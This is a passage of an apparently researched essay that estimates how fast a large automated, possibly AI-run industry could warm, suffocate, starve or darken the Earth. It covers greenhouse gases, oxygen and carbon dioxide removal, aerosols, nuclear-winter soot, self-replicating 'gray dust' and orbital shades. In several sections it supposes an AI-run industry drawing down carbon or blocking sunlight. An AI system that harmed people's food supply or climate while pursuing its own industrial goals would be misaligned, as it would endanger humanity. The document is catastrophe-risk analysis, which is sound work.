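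The atmospheric window gives a rough scale for how much forcing added gases could produce, because only about 20 to 40 watts per square metre of the surface's radiation now passes directly to space. A forcing of 20 watts per square metre would mean blocking much of that radiation, and no single gas absorbs evenly across the whole window. Mixing gases helps only modestly because their absorption bands overlap. *Radiative-convective model of warming Mars with artificial greenhouse gases* (Marinova, McKay and Hashimoto, 2005) found that the best mixture of four fluorinated gases was 16% more effective than the strongest of them alone.

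Results for Mars can mislead in other ways. Marinova and colleagues found that a partial pressure of about 0.2 pascals, two millionths of the pressure of Earth's air, could start runaway warming there. The added gas only has to warm the Martian poles enough for frozen carbon dioxide to evaporate, and that carbon dioxide then causes the rest of the warming. Earth has no polar store of frozen carbon dioxide. Schwieterman and colleagues borrowed a range of 1 to 100 parts per million from Marinova and colleagues and considered it in an atmosphere like Earth's, but they did not calculate the resulting climate. On Earth, even one part per million of CFC-115 would weigh 27 billion tonnes, about 90 times the 300 million tonnes in the test.

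The link between forcing and temperature also becomes unreliable at high temperatures. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, warming began to rise steeply between 34 and 48 watts per square metre of extra sunlight. A strong enough greenhouse effect might have a similar result, but it would be less likely than waste heat to set off a full runaway, because greenhouse gases add no energy of their own. To reach the runaway threshold, the warming would have to make the planet absorb much more sunlight, for example by melting ice or thinning clouds.

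Even a sudden release would take time to heat the planet. A forcing of 20 watts per square metre would at first warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by about 3 °C a year. The warming would slow as the planet began to shed the extra heat, and reaching 10 °C of warming would take over five years. Closing the factories would not reverse the warming, since about 83% of the CFC-115 in the air today will still be there in a century.

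## Removing oxygen or carbon dioxide from the air

An industry could also harm life by taking oxygen or carbon dioxide out of the air. People and animals need the oxygen, and plants need the carbon dioxide. The air holds about 360 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide by mass, so an industry could use up the carbon dioxide far more easily.

### The oxygen budget

Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, put the atmosphere's oxygen at 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles, or 1.19 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Photosynthesis would take about 2,000 years to produce that much, according to the geochemist Broecker's *Et tu, O2?*. That implies that photosynthesis produces around 600 billion tonnes of oxygen a year. Estimates that subtract the oxygen plants use themselves are about half as large.

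Almost none of this oxygen accumulates, because animals, microbes and fires consume it as they break down what plants have made. The total rises only when plant matter escapes decay, mainly by being buried in sea-floor sediment, and this takes millions of years to make much difference. Keeling and colleagues therefore describe the oxygen supply as a geological deposit that happens to be in the air. If all photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in plants, soil and permafrost decayed, oxygen would fall by only 1.2%.

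Huang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The global oxygen budget and its future projection*, estimated the yearly gains and losses for 1990 to 2005.

| Process | Oxygen (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Land plants, after natural respiration and decay | +16.0 |
| Release from the ocean | +1.7 |
| Burning fossil fuels | −25.2 |
| Fires | −5.9 |
| Human breathing | −3.1 |
| Livestock breathing | −2.2 |
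| Unexplained remainder | −2.7 |
| Net change | −21.2 |

The net change matches observations partly because Huang and colleagues chose the remainder to make it match. The table also makes breathing look like a permanent loss of oxygen, although people and livestock use only about as much oxygen as their food released while it grew.

The amount of oxygen in the air at La Jolla, California, fell by 0.032% between January 1992 and January 2009, according to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and other stations recorded nearly the same fall. Across the whole atmosphere, that is a loss of about 22 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, half the oxygen would be gone in 26,000 years. Keeling and colleagues estimate that the air had lost 0.13% of its pre-industrial oxygen by 2018.

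### How little oxygen people can live on

Oxygen's effect on the body depends on its partial pressure, the share of the air pressure that oxygen supplies. This pressure is about 21 kilopascals at sea level and falls with altitude, so mountain towns show what life with less oxygen would be like.

The highest permanent settlement on record was a Chilean mining village, now abandoned, at 5,340 metres, where the partial pressure of oxygen was 11.3 kilopascals. Martin, McKenna and Livina (2016), in *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation*, take this as roughly the lowest level at which a population could last. They find no evidence that people could persist for more than a generation on half of today's sea-level oxygen. At 8 kilopascals, an unadapted person stays usefully conscious for four or five minutes.

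Serious effects begin earlier. *The oxygen cycle and a habitable Earth* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that breathing 15% oxygen for an hour, instead of the usual 21%, lowers a healthy person's blood oxygen saturation from about 97% to 86%. In the 1990s, eight people lived with low oxygen for longer in Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona. Microbes in its rich soil used oxygen faster than its young plants made it, and after 16 months the level had fallen to 14%. The managers then trucked in liquid oxygen.

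Halving the oxygen is therefore a reasonable test of whether an industry could suffocate humanity. This would require removing 5.9 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. People at high altitude would be in danger well before the level fell by half. In La Paz, Bolivia, at about 3,600 metres, half the present oxygen would leave residents with as little as climbers now have on the summit of Everest.

### Why burning cannot use it up

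In a short 1970 article in *Science*, "Man's Oxygen Reserves", Broecker argued that fossil fuels would run out long before oxygen did. At the time, no one could measure the decline in atmospheric oxygen. The Scripps O2 Program, which has measured it since 1989, considers his basic point still valid.

| What burns | Oxygen used (kg) | Share of the supply |
|---|---|---|
| All living matter | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5% |
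| All vegetation, soils and permafrost | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2% |
| Fossil fuel reserves, high estimate | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.8% |
| 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6% |
| 10,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1% |

The first row comes from Freitas, who treated living matter as if it were all glucose. Glucose is 40% carbon, but he estimated that living matter is only 23% carbon, so the true share is probably nearer 0.3%. The next three rows use figures from Keeling and colleagues. The last row uses the larger estimate of all the fossil carbon in the ground and assumes, as they do, that burning 10 atoms of fossil carbon takes 14 molecules of oxygen.

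Burning everything in the second and last rows would use 4.3% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. For someone at sea level, the loss would feel like moving to an altitude of about 370 metres. Halving the oxygen would require burning 159,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, 16 times the larger estimate.

Martin and colleagues forecast a far more alarming loss of oxygen by fitting a parabola to a few decades of measurements and extending it for thousands of years. The curve falls to half the present oxygen level in about 3,600 years and to zero in about 4,400. They acknowledge that their model is mathematical rather than geophysical. Keeling and colleagues reject it because it amounts to assuming that fuel use will keep growing and the fuel will never run out. Even in a high-emission scenario, Huang and colleagues project that oxygen will fall only from 20.946% to 20.825% of the air by 2100, which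 would reduce the oxygen in each breath about as much as climbing 50 metres.

Sedimentary rocks contain much more carbon than fossil fuel deposits, enough to react with all the oxygen in the air many times over, but it is thinly spread. An industry would have to process about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of shale containing 1% carbon to use up half the oxygen. The carbon dioxide would become dangerous before the loss of oxygen did, because burning carbon replaces each molecule of oxygen with one of carbon dioxide. By the time oxygen had halved, carbon dioxide would make up about a tenth of the air, enough to knock people unconscious within minutes.

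### Binding oxygen to iron

Iron can take up oxygen without producing carbon dioxide. The richest iron ores are no use for this because they have already reacted with as much oxygen as they can hold. Ordinary rock still contains iron in a less oxidised form, which can react further:

4 FeO + O₂ → 2 Fe₂O₃

Four moles of FeO weigh 287 grams and react with one mole of oxygen, which weighs 32 grams, so removing each kilogram of oxygen takes 9.0 kilograms of FeO. Removing half the atmosphere's oxygen would take 5.3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. If usable FeO makes up 5% of the rock, the industry would have to dig up and crush 1.1 × 10²⁰ kilograms of rock. That is enough to cover all the world's land to a depth of about 270 metres, and as much material as people would extract in a million years at today's rate. Using basalt, which contains more iron, would roughly halve the amount of rock, but some of the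 iron in most rocks has already oxidised, which would increase it.

The rock would have to be ground finely, since oxygen hardly penetrates a solid block. Today's mills use roughly 90 kilojoules to grind a kilogram of hard rock to powder, so grinding all of it would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ joules. At 6 petawatts, the estimated ceiling for solar panels on all of Earth's land, grinding alone would take 51 years. This is an engineering bound, and better methods could in principle cut the time a great deal, because almost all the energy that goes into a mill becomes heat and very little goes into making new rock surface. But the estimate leaves out mining and transport and assumes that the powder reacts at once.

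Faster grinding would run into a second limit, the heat from the reaction. The reaction releases about 17 megajoules for each kilogram of oxygen, so halving the oxygen would release 1.0 × 10²⁵ joules, slightly more than the grinding takes. Spread over 51 years, that is 6.3 petawatts, or 12 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which would eventually warm the planet by nearly 10 °C. Unlike the electricity from the panels, all of this heat would add to what the climate already receives. If the industry removed the oxygen in less than about 9 to 15 years, the reaction heat would reach the published range for a runaway greenhouse. People would face lethal heat before they ran short of oxygen, however little energy the grinding took.

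The shale route has the same problem. It requires less rock, which would take about 11 years to grind at 6 petawatts, assuming the same energy per kilogram. But burning the carbon would release about 22 petawatts of heat, in addition to all the carbon dioxide.

### Separating oxygen and storing it

An industry could instead separate oxygen from the air as a gas, which avoids the reaction heat and takes little energy. The thermodynamic minimum, averaged over the removal of half the oxygen, is about 0.14 megajoules per kilogram. Large plants that separate air by cooling it use around 0.8. At 6 petawatts, removing half the oxygen would take five months at the thermodynamic minimum and two and a half years with present methods.

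The difficulty is keeping the oxygen out of the air afterwards. As a liquid, it would fill about 520,000 cubic kilometres, nearly the volume of the Black Sea, and it would have to stay at −183 °C. Large tanks of liquefied gas typically lose about 0.1% of their contents a day. At that rate, turning the escaping oxygen back into liquid would take at least 4 petawatts for as long as the store lasted. Deeper pools would lose a smaller share each day, but the oxygen would still return to the air if the cooling stopped for long.

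Storing the oxygen as compressed gas requires no cooling, but it takes about 1.8 kilograms of strong steel per kilogram of oxygen, or 10¹⁸ kilograms in all. That is about 12,000 times the iron in known reserves. The steel required depends mainly on the amount of gas, because raising the pressure makes a tank smaller but its walls thicker. Smelting the ore with electricity would also release oxygen, about three-quarters as much as the finished tanks could hold.

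Sending the oxygen into space would remove it permanently, but lifting a kilogram of it out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, almost four times as much energy as binding it to iron.

| Way of removing half the oxygen | Energy needed (joules) | Time at 6 petawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Separating it, thermodynamic floor | 8 × 10²² | 5 months |
| Separating it, present methods | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
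| Making steel tanks to store it | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 72 years |
| Grinding rock to bind it to iron | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 51 years |
| Sending it into space | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 200 years |

The steel figure assumes 13 megajoules per kilogram, about what steelmaking takes now. Using only the thermodynamic minimum energy would halve the time. Removing the whole atmosphere would take far longer. Even with perfectly efficient launches, lifting all the air into space would take about 1,700 years at 6 petawatts.

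If losing a quarter of the oxygen were enough to cause a catastrophe, binding it to iron would still take about 25 years.

### Carbon dioxide as a raw material

An industry that built its machines from carbon could take it from the air, which holds 9.1 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon as carbon dioxide. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, the same energy that burning the carbon would release. Because carbon dioxide is so dilute in air, collecting it takes at least about 1.5 megajoules more per kilogram of carbon. Converting all of it would therefore take at least about 3.1 × 10²² joules. A power supply of 6 petawatts could provide that much energy in two months.

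Real machines would need more energy. Existing equipment uses roughly 5 to 10 megajoules to capture each kilogram of carbon dioxide from air, and a converter might waste half its energy. Together these would stretch the two months to about five or six. Capturing the gas without making carbon from it could in theory take about a twentieth of the energy of full conversion.

People are still raising the concentration of carbon dioxide. Turning this year's emissions back into carbon would take at least 13 terawatts, two-thirds of the world's current energy use. An industry would have to be very large to lower the concentration quickly this way.

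An AI-run industry might also prefer sources of carbon other than the air. In Freitas's table of Earth's carbon, coal holds 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, more than ten times as much as the air, and most of it needs no conversion from carbon dioxide. Carbonate rocks hold about 10¹⁹ kilograms. Machines that float in the air would have more reason to use atmospheric carbon than machines near a coal seam. But even covering all the land with lightweight solar panels, along with their batteries and power lines, would use only about 2% of the carbon in the air. A large drawdown would therefore require either machines that need huge amounts of carbon or a deliberate decision to remove carbon dioxide.

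### What the ocean would return

Freitas estimates that the ocean contains about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of dissolved carbon, roughly 40 times as much as the air. It now absorbs 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year, Friedlingstein and colleagues report, because people have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. If that concentration fell far enough, the ocean would release carbon dioxide into the air instead.

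That small net flow is the difference between two much larger ones. About 80 billion tonnes of carbon pass from the sea into the air each year, and slightly more goes back. The flow out of the sea depends on conditions in the surface water, so removing carbon dioxide from the air would not immediately increase it. Even if no carbon went back, the sea would at first replace only about 9% of the air's present carbon each year. In a two-month drawdown, it could return no more than about 13 billion tonnes, less than 2% of what the machines removed.

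If carbon dioxide were removed more slowly, the ocean would have more time to replace it. The ocean's surface layer holds about as much carbon as the air and might release a tenth of it within a year or so. Deep water would release more over centuries, and keeping the concentration very low for that long would mean removing several thousand billion tonnes. Decaying plants and soils would also release carbon. Machines that turned the gas into carbon would need at least 84 terawatts, more than four times present energy use, to offset 80 billion tonnes a year from the sea alone. If the machines stopped, the concentration would begin to rise again, at first perhaps by 20 parts per million a year.

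Air also takes time to mix. The northern and southern hemispheres exchange their air over about a year, and exchange with the stratosphere takes longer. Drawing down carbon dioxide within weeks would require machines spread around the world, and plants near them would run short of it before plants elsewhere.

### The concentration at which plants fail

Most plants, including trees, wheat, rice and potatoes, use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which becomes inefficient when carbon dioxide is scarce. Studies of the biosphere's distant future usually put the limit for C3 plants at about 150 parts per million. Maize, sugar cane and many tropical grasses use another form, C4, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and can work down to about 10 parts per million.

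C3 plants fail gradually as the carbon dioxide concentration falls. Over short periods, many can still make more sugar than they use at 60 to 100 parts per million, but they grow too slowly to compete or reproduce well. In one growth experiment, a common C3 weed kept at 150 parts per million reached about a tenth of its normal size and produced no seed. Plants survived when the concentration fell to about 180 during the ice ages, but they grew much less than they do now. Harvests would therefore fail in many places before the concentration reached 150.

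Reaching that level from today's concentration would require removing 590 billion tonnes of carbon. At perfect efficiency, this would take 2.0 × 10²² joules, or 39 days at 6 petawatts. The weaker greenhouse effect would eventually make the planet around 4.5 °C cooler than it would be at today's concentration, but the ocean would delay most of the cooling for years. People would go hungry before most of this cooling occurred. They would not suffocate, because the air would lose only about 1% of its oxygen even if all photosynthesis stopped.

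### A trace gas and a bulk gas compared

The carbon an industry would have to remove to starve most plants weighs a thousandth as much as the oxygen it would have to remove to suffocate people. The table adds the time an industry needs to grow from today's energy use of 19 terawatts. It assumes that the industry puts all its energy into one task and stops growing at 6 petawatts.

| | Halving oxygen by binding it to iron | Lowering carbon dioxide to 150 parts per million |
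|---|---|---|
| Amount removed | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ kg of oxygen | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon |
| Energy needed | 9.6 × 10²⁴ joules | 2.0 × 10²² joules |
| Time at 6 petawatts | 51 years | 39 days |
| Time if energy use doubles every year | 58 years | 4.6 years |
| Time if it doubles every two weeks | 51 years | 4.4 months |

The energy ceiling determines how long it takes to remove oxygen, so faster growth hardly helps, while the time for carbon dioxide depends on growth. Carbon returning from the ocean would add several months to the 4.6 years, and machines that used three times the minimum energy would add about a year and a half. In the two-week case, the same inefficiency would add a little over two months, because the industry would already have reached its energy ceiling.

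The energy ceiling therefore protects the carbon dioxide plants need much less than it protects the oxygen people need. If the industry doubled every year, carbon dioxide would fall to 150 parts per million when the industry was using about 460 terawatts, less than a tenth of the land-solar ceiling.

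## Blocking sunlight

Blocking sunlight takes less material than any other way of changing the planet's climate. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 9,000 times the rate at which people use energy. An industry that warmed the planet with waste heat would have to generate all of that heat itself, whereas a speck of dust keeps intercepting sunlight for as long as it stays up. A few hundred million tonnes of fine dust would stop most of the sunlight. If that dust settled evenly on the ground, it would form a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

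### Optical depth

Optical depth, written τ, measures how much light a layer stops. If I₀ is the strength of the light that arrives, the part that gets through without hitting anything is

I = I₀e^(−τ)

An optical depth of 0.1 removes about 10% of the direct beam, an optical depth of 1 removes 63%, and 4.6 removes 99%. For particles of radius r and density ρ, with a total mass M spread over an area A,

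τ = 3QM/(4ρrA)

Q is the ratio of the area over which a particle intercepts light to the area of its shadow, and is about 2 for particles at least as wide as a wavelength of light. Halving the radius doubles the light that each kilogram blocks, but not once the particles are much smaller than a wavelength, because Q then falls steeply.

The cooling also depends on what happens to the intercepted light. Droplets of sulfuric acid absorb almost none of it and scatter most of it onwards, so most of it still reaches the ground, but from a slightly different direction. A sulfate layer with an optical depth of 0.1 therefore reduces the sunlight Earth absorbs by only about 1%, or 2 to 2.5 watts per square metre. Soot absorbs much of the light it intercepts, so it keeps far more sunlight from reaching the ground than sulfate does.

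### What Pinatubo did

The best measured case is the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's science academy, gives figures between 10 and 18 million tonnes for the sulfur dioxide that reached the stratosphere. There it formed about 30 million tonnes of acid droplets. If the droplets had a radius of half a thousandth of a millimetre, the formula gives an optical depth of about 0.1. Satellites measured a peak of around 0.15.

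At its peak the layer kept out about 3 watts per square metre, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts in total, some 80 times human energy use. The planet cooled by 0.3 to 0.5 °C within about a year. A lasting forcing of that size would eventually have cooled it by more than 2 °C, but thermal inertia slowed the cooling, and the droplets were gone before the temperature could fall that far. Losing 3 watts per square metre for one year removes 4.8 × 10²² joules, enough to cool the top 70 metres of the ocean by about 0.5 °C, which is consistent with the cooling that occurred.

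Particles in the stratosphere typically last one to two years because they are above the rain, which washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Temperatures recovered within a few years of Pinatubo's eruption, and there was no global food crisis. Tambora's 1815 eruption released roughly four times as much sulfur dioxide and brought summer frosts and failed harvests to parts of Europe and North America the next year.

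### Soot from burning cities

Most research on deeper darkness concerns nuclear war, in which burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues at Rutgers University used a NASA climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot released over the United States and Russia. That is about as much material as humanity extracts in 12 hours. A gram of fine soot blocks light over roughly 5 to 10 square metres, so this amount would have an optical depth of 1.5 to 3 if it spread evenly around the globe. In the model, sunlight at the ground fell by more than half. The planet cooled by 7 to 8 °C and was still 4 °C colder after ten years.

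Soot stays up longer than sulfate partly because sunlight heats it, and the warm air carries it higher. This happened to smoke from Australia's wildfires of 2019 and 2020, which the Royal Society reports rose as high as 35 kilometres.

Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150-million-tonne simulation in 2019 with a more detailed model, in which soot particles could stick together and grow. The soot fell out sooner, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. Overall, the two models' results are roughly similar. The serious disagreement is about whether that much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which both simulations assumed.

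A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested that assumption in 2018 by simulating the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million assumed in earlier work, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock and others objected that the district in the fire model contained too little fuel. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel on the ground. Nuclear winter remains uncertain for this reason, but this uncertainty is about fires and weather, and would not apply to particles that machines had carried up.

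Most deaths would be from hunger. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Their estimate assumes that international food trade stops, and better preparation could reduce the number of deaths. Still, the world's grain stocks would last only about four months without new harvests, so people could starve long before the deep ocean had cooled.

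### The Chicxulub impact

The asteroid impact that left the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago shows the effects of far greater optical depths. About three-quarters of all species died out. In 2017, Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the aftermath with 15 billion tonnes of soot, an amount based on what geologists find in rocks of that age. Spread evenly, that soot would have had an optical depth above 100. In the simulation, almost no sunlight reached the ground for more than a year.

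| Event or scenario | Material in the upper air | Greatest cooling | Typical time aloft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, measured | 10–18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide | 0.3–0.5 °C | 1–2 years |
| India–Pakistan war, 2007 model | 5 million tonnes of soot | 1.25 °C | about 6 years |
| US–Russia war, 2007 model | 150 million tonnes of soot | 7–8 °C | about 5 years |
| Chicxulub fires, 2017 model | 15 billion tonnes of soot | 28 °C on land, 11 °C at sea | several years |

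Researchers disagree about which material caused the damage. Julia Brugger and colleagues modelled only sulfate from the vaporised rock and found that the planet cooled by 26 °C. In 2023, Cem Berk Senel and colleagues argued for fine rock dust, which in their model stayed in the air for up to 15 years, cooled the planet by up to 15 °C and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years. All three models produced a long, freezing winter, although they simulated very different materials in the air.

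Fifteen billion tonnes is also far more than is needed to cause darkness. A few hundred million tonnes of soot would be enough to reach an optical depth of about 5. Because light falls off exponentially with optical depth, adding more soot beyond that point mostly makes the darkness last longer.

### Artificial aerosol programmes

Some scientists study whether people could imitate volcanoes to offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that the technology is not yet available for large-scale use. The Royal Society estimates that cooling the planet by 1 °C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly the amount released by the Pinatubo eruption.

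That range may be too narrow. When five climate models simulated an injection of 20 million tonnes a year, the forcing ranged from −0.8 to −2 watts per square metre. By the linear rule, each degree of cooling would require between 13 and 33 million tonnes a year. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites a stronger effect for the same mass, −2.5 watts per square metre and 2 °C of cooling. Models differ in how they simulate the movement and growth of the droplets. Larger injections also produce larger droplets, which reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner, so each additional tonne produces less cooling.

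The world has enough sulfur and energy for such a programme but lacks the aircraft. People already release several times as much sulfur dioxide each year as it would need, though near the ground, where it soon washes out. Lifting 10 million tonnes to 20 kilometres takes at least 2 × 10¹⁵ joules, which the world uses in under two minutes. The Royal Society estimates that 1 °C of cooling would require about 1,800 take-offs a day.

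Estimates of how long a fleet would take have recently fallen. Smith (2024) advises scenario writers to assume about two decades between a funded decision and the intended cooling. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) conclude in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that 1 °C of cooling by mid-century would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage. In 2026 Iris Aero proposed a simpler aircraft. According to SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*, the company could have prototypes in three years and a design ready for mass production about three years later. A programme delivering a million tonnes a year could then begin fairly soon, although Keith still thought large-scale cooling could take a couple of decades to start.

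Existing aircraft could start releasing particles earlier but would have to fly lower. Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* describes simulations by Duffey and colleagues in which particles released at lower altitudes still cool the planet, but cool it less and fall out faster than those released higher up.

An automated industry would save time mainly on building the fleet. Suppose it needed the same six years of development, took a year to build a fleet that could carry one million tonnes a year, and then doubled the fleet every year. It would reach 10 million tonnes a year after a little over ten years. If the fleet doubled every two weeks instead, growing from one million to 10 million tonnes would take seven weeks, and development would take up nearly all the time. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but test flights and the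 first factories would be harder to speed up.

### Sudden stopping

A reflective layer hides the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the injections stopped, the hidden warming would return, which is called termination shock. Half of the aerosols would be gone in about eight months. The Royal Society estimates that at least half of the hidden warming would return within ten years, and nearly all of it within one or two decades. Ending a programme that hid 3 °C would cause 1.5 °C of warming in a decade, at least five times the recent rate. A pause of a few months would do little harm.

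Tang and Kemp (2024) examined in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* whether a programme to block sunlight could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10 to 25% of the world's population together with the disruption of a critical global system. They found no direct effect on ecosystems that seemed remotely capable of this, although they did not rule out an unknown tipping point. Their main worry is that another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm, could stop the programme and prevent it from restarting. Survivors would then face rapid warming as well as the effects of that disaster. They conclude that the programme would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but increase the severity of the worst ones.

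Critics answer that restarting would be cheap and that governments would have months to do it. Tang and Kemp think this expects too much of governments in a crisis, and point to the chronic shortage of COVID-19 vaccines despite the enormous returns on making more. They cite one estimate that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, which would add up to about 36% over 50 years. Such estimates are few and vary widely, though, and a war that stopped the programme would cause a termination shock only if the programme had been hiding a lot of warming. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, also counts termination shock among the global catastrophic risks of geoengineering.

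Models differ in how abruptly they assume the cooling ends when sunlight blocking stops. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, assumes that temperatures immediately jump to the level they would have reached without the programme, and that the programme never restarts. In this model, the permanent loss of productivity rises more than in proportion to the warming that had been masked. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) instead phases out the reflection over five years. Climate models support something in between, since the particles leave the atmosphere within a year or two but the ocean warms more slowly.

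If an AI-run industry's sunshade failed, the danger would depend on what warming the shade had been offsetting. If that warming came from the industry's own waste heat, a failure that stopped every machine would also stop the heat. But if it came from carbon dioxide, the gas would stay in the air and the planet would warm once the shade was gone.

### Gray dust

In his 2000 study of self-copying machines, Freitas described a hypothetical "gray dust" that would darken the sky far faster. It would consist of tiny solar-powered machines, unlike any yet built, that float in the air and make copies of themselves from it until they block out the Sun.

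Freitas chose a machine 550 nanometres wide, about one wavelength of green light. Smaller machines would copy themselves faster and block more light per kilogram, but ultraviolet light would break them before they had multiplied enough. He assumed each machine could build its own mass in 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes. If new parts start working immediately, the population doubles every 32 minutes.

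He defined one optical depth as the point at which the machines' shadows add up to the area of Earth's surface. For machines of this size, that takes 3.7 × 10¹¹ kilograms. For radii between 100 and 1,000 nanometres, it takes from 1.4 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² kilograms. If T is the time a machine needs to build its own mass, R is Earth's radius and r is the machine's, a population that starts from one machine gets there after

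t = T ln(4R²/r²)

The expression in brackets is the number of machines, about 2 × 10²⁷. Its natural logarithm is 63, so t is 2.0 days. The population passes 1% of that number only three and a half hours before growth ends, so there is very little time between the first detectable dimming and the full effect.

Exponential growth then ends because the machines shade one another. If M₁ is the mass at one optical depth, the growth is roughly

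dM/dt = (M₁/T)(1 − e^(−M/M₁))

When M is small, this is ordinary exponential growth. When M is large, the right-hand side levels off at M₁/T because the machines all share the same sunlight. Freitas calls this the opacity brake. He calculated that turning the rest of the air's carbon into machines would take another 72 days.

At one optical depth, 37% of the direct sunlight would still get through because the machines' shadows overlap, so the sky would not be black. Cutting the light to 1% would take 4.6 optical depths, which would add only about three hours at the rate Freitas assumed. The machines' mass would be about two and a half times that of the soot in the largest nuclear-war simulations, so it could plausibly cause a disaster. But it is doubtful that machines could multiply like this at all.

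The replication time matters most, and 2,750 seconds is too short even by the study's own reasoning. Its formula for solar power gives 3,700 to 14,700 seconds for a machine of this size, depending on the strength of the light, so darkness would take 2.7 to 11 days. Replicating every 2,750 seconds would also require too much energy. At one optical depth, the machines would use 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts to build copies. Freitas assumes they turn 5% of the light that hits them into useful energy, so they would need about one and a half times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

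Living things give another comparison. Some bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes in rich food, but algae, which live on sunlight, take longer.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from one machine to one optical depth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | Freitas's assumption | 2 days |
| 42 minutes to 2.8 hours | Freitas's formula for solar power | 2.7–11 days |
| 2 hours | fastest algae | 8 days |
| 1 day | many ocean algae | 3 months |
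| 2 weeks | fast automated industry | 3.5 years |

Building from air alone is just as speculative. Freitas assumed a machine made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, with carbon making up 62% of its mass. He examined three existing designs for nanomachine parts. These four elements made up 91% of one design and less than 40% of the other two. The rest was mostly silicon and sulfur, which air contains only in traces. He thought a machine without silicon and sulfur was possible in theory but very difficult to make.

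The machines would also have trouble finding a suitable altitude. Rain removes fine particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, though in still air the machines would take 16 years to fall 10 kilometres. If they lasted a week on average, they would have to double at least once every five days or so to multiply faster than they washed out. Above the rain, at 20 kilometres, the air is so thin that collecting enough carbon dioxide would take about 15 times as long as at the ground. Reaching an optical depth of one would then take around 40 days. Freitas suggests that machines could compress the air to speed up collection, perhaps tenfold, but this would take up space inside them.

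Finally, the two-day figure leaves out travel time. Descendants of a single machine would need about a month to drift around the world at ordinary wind speeds. Two days is possible only if the machines start out spread across the planet, so the figure is best read as the shortest time possible under extremely generous assumptions.

### Shades and collectors in orbit

Unlike particles in the atmosphere, a shade in space would not settle out or be washed away by rain. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel described a shade made of trillions of small, thin craft near L1, a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where an object can stay between Earth and the Sun. It would block 1.8% of sunlight, about 4 watts per square metre, and weigh about 20 million tonnes. The Royal Society cites a cost of 1 to 20 trillion dollars for such shades and reports that recent assessments find the technical barriers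 prohibitive.

Launch capacity is the barrier. Rockets now put roughly 3,000 tonnes a year into orbit. The table's figures come from applying the growth formula to that rate and assuming that mass rises in proportion to the light blocked.

| Sunlight blocked | Mass | Constant launch rate | Doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 20 million tonnes | 6,700 years | 12 years | 8 months |
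| 10% | 110 million tonnes | 37,000 years | 15 years | 9 months |

These times are somewhat too short, because a rocket can carry only about a third as much to L1 as to low orbit. That adds one or two doublings, and the trip adds some months. Energy is no obstacle either. Lifting 20 million tonnes out of Earth's gravity takes at least 1.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is less than a day of human energy use, although real rockets use many times more than this minimum.

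Blocking 10% of sunlight would cool the planet by 18 °C by the linear rule, and spreading ice would cool it further by reflecting more sunlight. Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke found in 2010 that the oceans in their climate model froze over completely once sunlight fell by 6 to 9%. The freezing would take decades, however, and the shade would need constant steering because objects near L1 drift away within months if left alone.

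An industry might also block sunlight by accident, with solar collectors in orbit. A collector in low orbit shades Earth for somewhat more than a third of the time. Blocking 1% of sunlight would take about 3.5 million square kilometres of these collectors, which would weigh 350 million tonnes if they were as light as the plastic solar films that Binder designed. They would supply about 40 times present energy use. A collector in geostationary orbit shades Earth at most 5% of the time, so enough of them to block 1% of sunlight would supply nearly 500 times present energy use. If the industry used that energy on the ground, its waste heat would warm the planet far more than the shading cooled it.

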